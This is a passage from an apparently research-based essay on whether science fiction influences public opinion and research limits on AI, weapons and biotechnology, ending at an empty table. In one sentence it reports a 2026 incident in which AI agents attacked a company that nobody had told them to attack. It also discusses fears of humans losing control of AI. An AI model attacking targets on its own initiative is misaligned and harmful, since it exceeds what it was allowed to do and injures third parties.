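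Neither the reminder of the films nor the wording made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong but give no figure for it in Good Authority. Only a few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained in their own words why they feared letting machines decide whom to kill. Others gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

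Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions, so being reminded of the films probably caused the extra opposition among fans who answered the film questions first. The experiment did not control what those fans had watched over the previous decades, so it can't show the effect of long-term viewing. The films may have made them wary of armed robots, or they may have chosen the films because such machines already fascinated or worried them. The result also needs repeating on a new sample, because researchers who look for effects in subgroups can easily find one by chance.

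Young and Carpenter found no effect in the whole sample. They would probably have detected a large effect, but they could have missed a small one, because chance alone can make two halves of a 1,000-person sample differ by up to about six percentage points.

Carpenter had already tested the label separately, soon after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. She reported the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, she asked half about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". The difference in opposition between the two groups was within the survey's margin of error. Nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed the weapons. A majority also supported a campaign to ban them, whether or not its name included "killer robots". Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern rather than creating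 it.

The *Terminator* films have been famous since 1984, so the phrase "autonomous weapons" may bring them to mind on its own. If so, both groups were already thinking of killer robots, and changing the label could not show how the films had affected their attitudes. Neither experiment rules this out, because neither had a comparison group that had never heard of such stories.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that public support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that all his scenarios favoured the weapons, and that plain questions are the best guide to what the public thinks. Horowitz replied there in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that political debate always supplies some context, so researchers should find out how much it matters. They were largely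 measuring different things, since a person can oppose a weapon in general and accept it when there seems to be no alternative. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, earlier experiments relied almost entirely on Americans and often used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval.

Reading or watching a story may change attitudes more than being reminded of one. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris report three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no evidence that it also lowered people's trust in politics, as is usually assumed.

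### Cultivation theory and what regular viewers think

The result among science-fiction fans fits cultivation theory, which the communication scholar George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. They argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe the real world resembles the one on the screen. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres, since crime dramas and science fiction portray the world differently. The theory could explain why years of films affect viewers when a brief reminder does not. The effect it predicts depends on what the films show, so it is not always fear.

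In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked people whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI. They reversed the score for the ban and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). The second survey let them test whether following news or science fiction predicted a change in a person's score.

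Following technology news more often predicted slightly higher support, by 0.10 points for each step up a four-answer scale from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. For watching science fiction, the gain per step was 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. A large average effect of science fiction is unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about an eighth of a point between the least and most frequent viewers.

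A six-month comparison could miss the slow influence that cultivation theory describes, because people frightened by films years earlier would already have been afraid in March. But the March answers also showed no significant link between science fiction and support for AI. This does not contradict Young and Carpenter's result for fans, because Young and Carpenter asked about specific titles and about weapons, while Brewer and colleagues asked about the whole genre and AI in general.

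Science fiction viewing did predict a change in attitudes when combined with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, those who watched the most science fiction ended up more favourable to AI than those who watched the least, with predicted scores of 2.89 and 2.30. Among heavy viewers of science fiction, those who often talked about technology ended up less favourable than those who rarely did, with predicted scores of 1.77 and 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that positive news makes the friendly robots in films more believable, while people may dwell on the menacing ones in conversation.

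These combinations explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes. They also largely cancel out, so by the published coefficients, a person who watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about technology nearly every day would have about the same attitude as one who hardly did any of these.

Dark stories about a technology may even be associated with enthusiasm for it. In February 2024 researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that do not yet exist, uploading a human mind to a computer and terraforming (making another planet habitable). People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support both, even though the series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds enduring servitude and repeated electrocution. The table shows the difference in support, on a scale from 0 to 4, between people at the bottom and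 top of each scale of media use.

| | Science fiction | Science or technology news |
|---|---|---|
| AI in 2020, change over six months (Brewer and colleagues) | 0.06, not significant | 0.30 |
| Uploading minds, 2024 | 0.93 | 1.26 |
| Terraforming, 2024 | 0.48 | 1.23 |

The 2024 differences are larger partly because the researchers surveyed people only once and couldn't account for their earlier attitudes. They also found that people who felt immersed in science fiction were keener on terraforming. But they gave everyone who rarely watched it an immersion score of zero, so the score reflects both whether people watch science fiction and how absorbed they become in it.

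Correlations like these could reflect self-selection. Someone who longs to live on Mars will probably watch more films set there. In both surveys, the researchers adjusted for age, education, religion and politics, but they couldn't adjust for a curiosity about machines that they never measured. Brewer and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring viewing first and attitudes later, though an unmeasured interest could still influence both.

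Studies of biotechnology also give little support to the idea that science fiction turns its audience against research. Matthew Nisbet and Robert Goidel found in 2007 that people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone embryos for their cells rather than to produce a child. Later researchers found a similar link with support for gene editing. Again, these links may exist because people who already like new technology are drawn to the genre.

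Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published a national telephone survey of 1,536 Americans about nanotechnology in 2004, about two years after Crichton's novel *Prey* came out. Most people knew little about nanotechnology, but they expected more benefits than risks and were more hopeful than worried. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices, not a swarm of self-replicating machines. Evidently *Prey* had not caused general alarm, but a national average can't show whether it frightened its own readers, and there was no comparable survey from before the novel.

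### Thirty years of AI in *The New York Times*

News coverage might spread fear even if films do not. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

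Coverage of AI rose sharply from 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015 in posts on Reddit, an online discussion site.

The increase is uncertain, partly because the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear even if only one of the three workers marked it, since a stricter rule missed too many cases. When they checked this method on paragraphs about military AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express the concern. They illustrated loss of control with *Ex Machina* and with Skynet, the hostile computer system in *Terminator*, so their count may be skewed towards fears that resemble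 film plots.

Films probably did not cause the increase. In *The New York Times*, the association between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, well before fear of losing control became common. Some later articles reported researchers' own worries. In 2009 the newspaper described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, and Horvitz had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI. As with recombinant DNA, journalists were partly passing on a warning scientists had already given.

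The data end more than six years before the release of ChatGPT, so they show how the fear developed but not what newspapers print now. In a smaller study in 2020, Brewer and colleagues examined 114 stories from eight American news organisations and found that 55% presented AI as a means of social progress, while 33% presented it as a Pandora's box, a source of runaway or catastrophic harm. They defined their categories differently from Fast and Horvitz, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined into one trend.

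The public seems to have been gloomier than the press. In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 13% gave an answer in the Pandora's box category, which included surveillance and lost jobs as well as the end of the world, while 9% mentioned progress. People who followed technology news were more likely to give either kind of answer, but watching science fiction didn't predict either one.

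### Fiction as a way of imagining the future

Fiction also gives people material for imagining what might go wrong, an influence that questions about support for AI may miss. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom was studying science or engineering. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022 and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students described a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately explained what they expected to happen.

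Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, and many first pictured a bad future using images from *Terminator*. They found good futures harder to describe, and often described only robots doing housework. But they rarely treated films as predictions. Most thought science fiction exaggerated something true, while six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. The students generally placed its catastrophes one or two centuries away.

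Science fiction influenced even people who avoided it. Only 15 of the students liked the genre, and one student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This somewhat supports the sceptic's objection to the killer-robot experiments, because it suggests that researchers would struggle to find a comparison group these stories had never influenced.

Fiction was much less prominent in the American surveys. Only 11% of Brewer and colleagues' respondents mentioned it as the first thing that came to mind about AI. The students were a small and unrepresentative group, but much of the difference probably arose because the surveys asked different questions. People may well think of a film when they have to imagine a terrible future, but they give reasons when explaining why they oppose a weapon.

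Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that experts also rely on fiction in this way. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. There are few historical examples of a technology ending the world, so people draw on novels and films instead.

A familiar story can also help defenders of a technology. According to Policy Forum, scientists and politicians who supported human embryo research in the 1990s were more likely than its opponents to mention *Frankenstein* or *Brave New World*. They reassured people by using the stories as examples of what they were not doing. Vicsek and Pinter found that a few students had reacted against science fiction's gloom and become more positive about AI. The researchers also warn that people may dismiss a real danger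 because it sounds like a film plot.

Experience with AI tools seems to weaken fiction's influence. The students in the later interviews had used ChatGPT and similar tools, and they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs. But others thought rapid progress had made the films look more realistic.

### Do films bias AI policy?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that films have distorted it. *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies* (2016), from the technology think tank ITIF, dismissed warnings about losing control of AI as part of a "paranoia about evil machines" more than 200 years old. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) makes much the same case.

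In law reviews, the argument is that decades of stories about murderous computers have encouraged audiences to see AI negatively, and that this hostility distorts decisions about whether to pause AI development or license advanced systems. On this view, a pause may be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo, and licensing may stifle innovation, so policymakers should allow for the influence of science fiction before they act.

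The claim that science fiction turns audiences against AI is weak for the public as a whole. Brewer and colleagues found no overall link between science fiction and opposition to AI, and the average American in their survey leaned slightly in favour of it. The best evidence for the claim concerns heavy viewers who often talked about technology and fans whom Young and Carpenter had just reminded of films. Brewer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which support for AI was lowest among people who saw an alarming message with menacing images, including some of Skynet, and highest among people who saw an optimistic message with friendly robots.

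None of these studies tested whether such attitudes lead to research pauses or licences. Calling the influence a bias assumes that people worry more than they should, and showing that requires separate evidence about the danger. A film can make someone afraid of a real hazard, so the source of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified.

The warning that research pauses are hard to lift does not depend on films, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Scientists ended both the recombinant DNA moratorium and the bird flu pause within about a year, but the US government's halt on new gain-of-function funding lasted more than three years.

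### Why public attitudes are not research norms

These studies measure what people say in questionnaires or interviews, not the content of research rules. Brewer and colleagues asked about "banning artificial intelligence altogether", and Carpenter asked about a ban on weapons. The limits scientists write for themselves are usually much narrower, such as a containment level for one class of experiment. A person might support a complete ban on AI and have no opinion about which details of a model its developers should publish.

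The samples also poorly represent the people who write rules. A representative group of 1,000 Americans will include few, if any, virologists or AI researchers. Eleven people signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, and a group that small could consist entirely of science-fiction fans. If fans are unusually common among scientists, the effect that Young and Carpenter found among fans, a minority of the public, could matter more than its absence in the majority.

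Public attitudes might still affect a norm indirectly, by making an outside law more likely. Average scores are weak evidence about this, since politicians may respond to a small number of very angry voters, as some state legislators did over chemtrails.

A more direct test would study the people who set the limits. Researchers could show some biosafety committee members an alarming film clip, others an alarming news report and the rest neither, then ask them all to set limits for the same proposed experiment. They could also compare drafts of a rule written before and after a film or scandal. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter instead interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their events.

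## Interviews and policy records: whether fiction reaches the people who write rules

For a study published in 2016, Carpenter interviewed leaders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and attended its events, looking for fiction's influence on people who were trying to create a rule. Scholars of international relations had often asserted that popular culture affects global policy, but they had rarely studied this through direct observation.

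She built on "constitutive" theories of fiction, in which a film affects what people in a debate can easily picture, name or joke about, even if no particular vote depends on it. In a causal theory, by contrast, the film makes a diplomat vote differently. Constitutive influence is more plausible, but it is also much harder to disprove.

### How campaigners handled the films

In May 2014 governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, and delegates from 87 countries spoke or asked questions. Carpenter's account of the meeting, *The Skynet Factor* in Good Authority, says that campaigners made legal, moral and practical arguments for "meaningful human control" over the choice of targets, while science fiction filled the press coverage. Carpenter had noted in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that journalists and independent bloggers did most of the science-fiction framing, and the campaign's own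 organisations much less.

The campaigners did sometimes refer to films. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published articles in 2014 called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The campaign's name also brings such films to mind. Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that the term "killer robots" seemed to affect media coverage, although it made no difference to public support in her survey. The films may therefore have brought the campaign publicity without winning it many supporters.

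Opponents of the campaign also used the films. Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and presented his own approach as the objective one. Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who defends autonomous weapons, accused the campaign of "pathos" and "hype". Campaigners who expect this treatment have good reason to keep films out of their speeches and to play down the films' influence when a researcher asks about it. Carpenter also watched campaigners at events, which is a partial check on what they say in interviews.

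She also noticed that jokes about science fiction could ease the tension in an ugly argument and remind people on opposite sides that they had something in common. A questionnaire would probably miss this effect. She didn't have a name for it and asked her blog readers to suggest one.

She interviewed advocates, but diplomats would write any treaty. And a weapons treaty would bind armies, unlike a limit that researchers set for themselves.

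Negotiations on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. In 2017 a formal group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons replaced the earlier informal meetings. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia voting against. The group has a mandate to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. As of early October 2026, no treaty bans these weapons.

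### *WarGames* at Camp David

The best-documented case of a film leading to a government order began with President Reagan watching *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager with a home computer breaks into the system at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016) reports in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. One of the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker, had arranged the screening, according to *This Day In History, 1983* (2018), a blog post quoting the magazine Mental Floss.

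The next Wednesday Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards, described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed a classified directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

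The screening and the directive are the easiest parts of this story to check. The White House log of the films Reagan watched, *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), lists *Return of the Jedi* two days before *WarGames*. TWZ's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* also dates the *WarGames* screening to 4 June and links to the Reagan Library's list of films. The text of the directive is public.

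The steps in between are less certain. The CIA's archive holds a 12-page draft under almost the same title, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*, catalogued under 1 September 1983. Officials were therefore drafting within three months of Reagan's question. This timing fits Kaplan's account, but the project could also have begun before anyone saw the film. Kaplan relied on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, so his account is much better than hearsay, but anyone who described the conversation to him was recalling it about thirty years later.

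The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins with advances in microelectronics and the risks they brought. This opening is little evidence either way on whether a film influenced the policy, since officials were unlikely to cite Hollywood in a classified order.

Reagan's diary points to a possible source other than *WarGames* for a related worry. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 June 1983, two days after he questioned Vessey, Reagan recorded a National Security Council meeting on security at nuclear installations. He connected the subject with a congressman, John Dingell, who "has been trying for headlines", and didn't mention *WarGames*. After watching *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, he wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 that it "left me greatly depressed".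 A similar entry linking *WarGames* to computer security would be better evidence than a recollection.

The story has also changed in retelling. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kaplan said the directive came ten months after Vessey's answer, instead of fifteen. MEL Magazine's oral history, *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, told readers they could thank the film's star, Matthew Broderick, for the lack of accidental nuclear wars.

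People who knew Reagan disagree about what he took from the film. A Washington Times columnist (2018) who had watched hundreds of films with him called it the only one he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking as president, but stressed the danger of an accidental war. The Heritage Foundation's publicity for Mark Weinberg's memoir, *Movie Nights with the Reagans*, links the film to missile defence. The film can't have inspired that programme, because Reagan announced it in March 1983, more than two months before the film opened.

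### What officials already knew

Government specialists had known about the weakness for years. In April 1967, shortly before the Defense Department began building the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, the engineer Willis Ware warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and roam through it. According to Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, the project's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, reacted by begging his superior not to impose a security requirement, comparing it to demanding that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

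Some officials had also acted before 1983. In 1977 President Carter signed a directive on protecting telecommunications, which NSDD-145 later replaced, and in 1981 the Defense Department set up a computer security centre. Vessey could answer within a week because he asked Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew the NSA was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and expected those countries to learn to do the same.

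Ware had helped with the film. In 1980 Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked him whether a military computer would accept calls from an ordinary telephone line, which they doubted. He told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Reagan was therefore reacting to a dramatised version of a warning from one of the government's own advisers.

Congress might have produced a policy without Reagan. In October 1983 its auditors testified that the government needed a comprehensive policy (GAO, *Telecommunications Security and Privacy*, 1983). A House subcommittee issued its own recommendations in April 1984, and the auditors later found the president's directive broadly in line with them (GAO, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, 1985). But Congress had also noticed *WarGames*. A House committee's report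 on a 1984 computer-crime bill included a statement from a telecommunications company's representative, who called the film a realistic representation of what a personal computer could do.

The film probably drew the president's attention to a known problem sooner than a report would have. Kaplan goes a little further and says it brought Ware's concerns to senior policymakers for the first time. The plot had much less influence on the content of the directive. Latham was its main author, and it put the NSA, his former employer, in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones.

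That provision led Congress to override the directive. The law barred the NSA from spying on Americans, and Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, got the overriding act passed. Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics. When it returned about a dozen years later, senior officials had forgotten the directive or had never heard of it. The president's interest had started the process but did not sustain the policy. The directive also restricted no research, so even this well-documented case shows a film reaching officials, not scientists who were limiting their own work.

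### What AI researchers read

For *What AI Researchers Read* (2023), Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed roughly twenty AI researchers about their reading and what it had meant to them. Some said fiction was part of what drew them to the field, and some said it had helped them think about the ethics of their work.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these interviews. As with the surveys of science-fiction viewers, an earlier interest in machines may explain both the reading and the career, and the interviews had no comparison group from another branch of computing. People who agree to discuss their reading probably read more than their colleagues. When asked which books influenced them, they are also likely to name some, because a novel is a more interesting explanation for a career than a scholarship or a helpful supervisor.

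Self-report is more trustworthy about present habits. If a researcher says she uses a novel to explain a risk to students, others could confirm it. But using a novel to think about ethics is still several steps from writing a limit on research. To connect them, an interviewer would need to question people who had drafted a particular rule and check their answers against drafts and emails. References to *The Andromeda Strain* in letters and minutes about recombinant DNA have the advantage that nobody wrote them to please an interviewer.

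Fiction could even make restraint harder by influencing careers. If stories about intelligent machines attract people who want to build them, any future norm would have to restrain more researchers.

### Shared pictures of the future

Some scholars think single books or films are too narrow a focus, and instead study sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared pictures of the future that institutions back. Sheila Jasanoff, who developed the idea, defined them as visions of desirable futures that are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed". Others extend the term to feared futures. A film about killer robots isn't an imaginary by itself, but it might contribute to one if ministries, companies or funders began to plan around the same picture.

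Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) apply the idea to AI in *The Stories We Govern By*, comparing one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns in *The Problem* (2025) that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, and calls for an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that technology can solve every material problem and that regulation gets in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) puts the needs of marginalised communities first in its 2022 research philosophy, and defends the choice not to build harmful systems.

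Oldenburg and Papyshev ask what future each text describes, who gains or loses in it, what part science plays and whether people can still change course. They conclude that each of the three camps treats the future as nearly fixed unless everyone adopts its remedy. They find similar assumptions in government policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into classes of risk in advance. President Biden's 2023 order used a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations to trigger regulation of a model. President Trump's 2025 order presents AI as a contest for global leadership, a view they connect with Andreessen's camp.

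The method shows resemblance between documents. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or something else, and they suggest that later researchers interview the people involved. The dates are also a problem, because MIRI's text appeared after both Biden's order and the AI Act and so can't have influenced either. MIRI had been making similar arguments for years, but comparing documents doesn't show whether any official had listened. Andreessen's manifesto did come out before Trump's order.

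There are also more ordinary explanations for the similarities. European product-safety law commonly sorts goods by risk, and regulators may like a computing threshold because developers can estimate how much computing a model will require before they train it. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same belief in a predictable future in Brazil, Russia and China, though they also report that Chinese policy does not use the language of speculative existential risk. If governments with such different politics all plan this way, the belief may come from planning itself.

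Bakiner (2023) gets closer to the people who write rules by analysing 302 responses sent to officials about the draft AI Act. The study found that different groups framed their concerns in conflicting ways. Researchers could compare the responses with successive drafts of the act to see whose demands survived, then ask the drafters why.

### Four uses of fiction

Fiction can serve people who make or oppose rules in at least four ways, and the evidence for each is of a different quality.

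*WarGames* is the strongest case of fiction setting the agenda, because someone with the power to order a study saw the film and asked for one. A similar claim about Reagan's missile-defence programme looks weaker. ICDS says that science-fiction writers who advised him inspired it. But a member of his administration wrote in a memoir, available on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's website, that "the vision came from Ronald Reagan", who had discussed the concept for years with a few scientists and close associates.

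Policy records contain clear cases of fiction supplying an example to people who write rules. In 2010 a group of experts brought together by two British research councils wrote five principles for robotics and discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional "three laws", under which robots must not harm people. The group used the laws mainly to explain what it was rejecting. It called them fictional devices that nobody had meant for real use, and gave the duties to the people who design and operate robots. In 2017 members of the European Parliament mentioned *Frankenstein* and Asimov's laws in a resolution asking for legislation on robotics.

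Officials can also refer to a film without repeating its warning. ICDS quotes Sir Andrew Pulford, then head of Britain's Royal Air Force, who said that "a Terminator 2-type world" of machines making their own decisions was "undoubtedly coming". In the quoted remark, he used the film to describe a trend and did not call for a ban.

Wareham's articles show that campaigners tried to recruit allies through fiction, but not that anybody joined as a result. The survey experiments on killer robots give little reason to expect a large effect on the general public. Such surveys could easily miss an effect on the few people who become activists, and interviews with new recruits would be a better way to look for it.

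The use of fiction to discredit opponents is well documented, and it isn't confined to weapons. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe how Andreessen dismisses critics of technology as "Luddites" or "communists" and associates their worries with *Frankenstein* and *Terminator*. The tactic works equally well against sound and foolish warnings because it doesn't address the hazard. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on rule-makers, although Melzer's audience in Geneva would have been a good group to study first.

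## How AI researchers and companies drafted their own limits

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's terms of reference listed several reasons for the study, including popular films about losing control of intelligent machines and "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms". Nobody has produced a document that similarly links films to the limits on recombinant DNA research. The panel was supposed to consider guidelines for research, but it ended up suggesting that scientists reassure the public.

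### The 2009 panel and the 2017 principles

The panel had 25 members, all established researchers, and met at Asilomar in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explain that they chose the site partly for its symbolism, but say the meeting resembled the biologists' 1975 meeting only in its aim of being socially responsible. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium, whereas AI researchers were openly disappointed by their own slow progress.

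One subgroup examined the fears found in science fiction. It doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. It proposed telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and doing more research on how to verify what complex systems will do. It did not ask researchers to give up any experiments. Public alarm had helped bring about the study and set part of its agenda, but it did not lead to any limits on research.

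Another subgroup worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to write better computer viruses, though it knew of no such case at the time. That was a good forecast. In the most serious incident of 2026, however, AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, which is closer to what the sceptical subgroup had doubted.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the warnings of 2009 came from outside the field and that the panel found them alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he says, because machine perception had finally started to work. Films about hostile computers can't explain the change, because they had been around the whole time. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also traces that project to the panel.

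By the middle of the decade, newspapers were illustrating articles on AI with the cyborg from *Terminator*. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complained that critics attacked film plots instead of researchers' arguments. He wrote that most serious writers on the subject rejected the idea of a robot uprising and instead feared machines that were indifferent to people.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and executives to Asilomar to agree on principles for AI. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they were drafted. The organisers compiled a long list of opinions from existing reports, surveyed the participants and revised the list. Small groups then debated it, and the organisers polled everybody on each version of each principle. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

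A high approval threshold removes anything a small minority dislikes, and the effect is visible in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The *Principles* says an arms race in autonomous weapons "should be avoided" and that systems able to improve themselves rapidly must be subject to strict controls. It doesn't say what the controls are or who would check them, and it doesn't identify any experiment that anyone should stop.

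Some signers wanted the principles to sound less like the films. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle that people should not make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs than about Skynet. Gizmodo described that principle as a warning never to underestimate AI, which is stronger than the wording the participants had agreed to.

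The organisers mentioned growing public interest in AI as background to the meeting, so public attention probably affected its timing, but it had less visible effect on the content of the principles. California's legislature later endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution (State of California, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, 2023).

### Limits on publication, 2019 and 2020

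OpenAI, a company, set the first of these norms that involved withholding work. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a short prompt with fluent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

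As in 1974, researchers gave the warning first and newspapers amplified it, this time with headlines about a program too dangerous to release. Public worry may have had an earlier influence by suggesting which harms to look for. Fake news had been a political issue since the 2016 American election, and OpenAI's announcement compared machine-written text to "deepfakes", realistic forged videos.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was thin support for relaxing its limit, because it came from nine months of experience with weaker versions. Withholding the model would also have protected little by then, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of it in August.

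*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in September and October 2019. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at the two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 59% supported reviewing work before publication if it had some chance of causing harm. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. OpenAI's decision to describe GPT-2 but hold back the model was therefore closer to researchers' views than its critics suggested. People who care about such questions may have been more likely to reply, so actual support for review before publication could be lower.

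The survey also allows a rare comparison between the people who write norms and the public. Researchers placed less importance than Americans in general did on making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. They were firmer about weapons, with about 58% strongly opposed to other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons and 31% saying they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work.

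A few months later NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began to require a statement in every submission about the work's possible effects on society. A group of younger computer scientists had proposed something similar in 2018, after a series of scandals involving technology companies. But the conference did not require authors to avoid the harms they described. It told them that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and that those doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences. In 2021 it made the requirement part of a checklist.

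### A demand to stop, 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter quoted one of the 2017 principles and cited human cloning and gain-of-function research as technologies that society had already paused. It also asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization".

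The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training resembles the recombinant DNA appeal of 1974, but most of its signers could not carry out what they were asking for. The eleven scientists who signed the 1974 appeal included some who were about to do the experiments in question and could choose not to. Few of the 2023 signers worked for a company able to train anything larger than GPT-4, and none of the leading laboratories paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had founded a new AI company the same month.

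Its wording was also hard to apply, because there is no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" and a developer can't be sure how capable a model will be until after training. The 1974 letter had described particular combinations of DNA, which a biologist could recognise in advance.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Later in 2023 specialists offered a conditional version of the pause. ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tested AI models, urged companies to say in advance which abilities would be too dangerous to handle with their existing precautions. The group argued that people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept such a policy, since they disagreed about how dangerous the models were, not about what to do if a test found danger. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework that September, and OpenAI followed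 in December.

A framework starts with a capability threshold. For biological weapons, the threshold might be the ability to help a person do significantly more harm than they could with a textbook or a search engine. The company then needs a test, such as having experts question the model or comparing how far people get with and without its help. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from theft. Others stop users from getting dangerous answers. The company also states what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready, such as delaying release or stopping training.

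The table gives the original versions of the two policies. Both companies have rewritten them since.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
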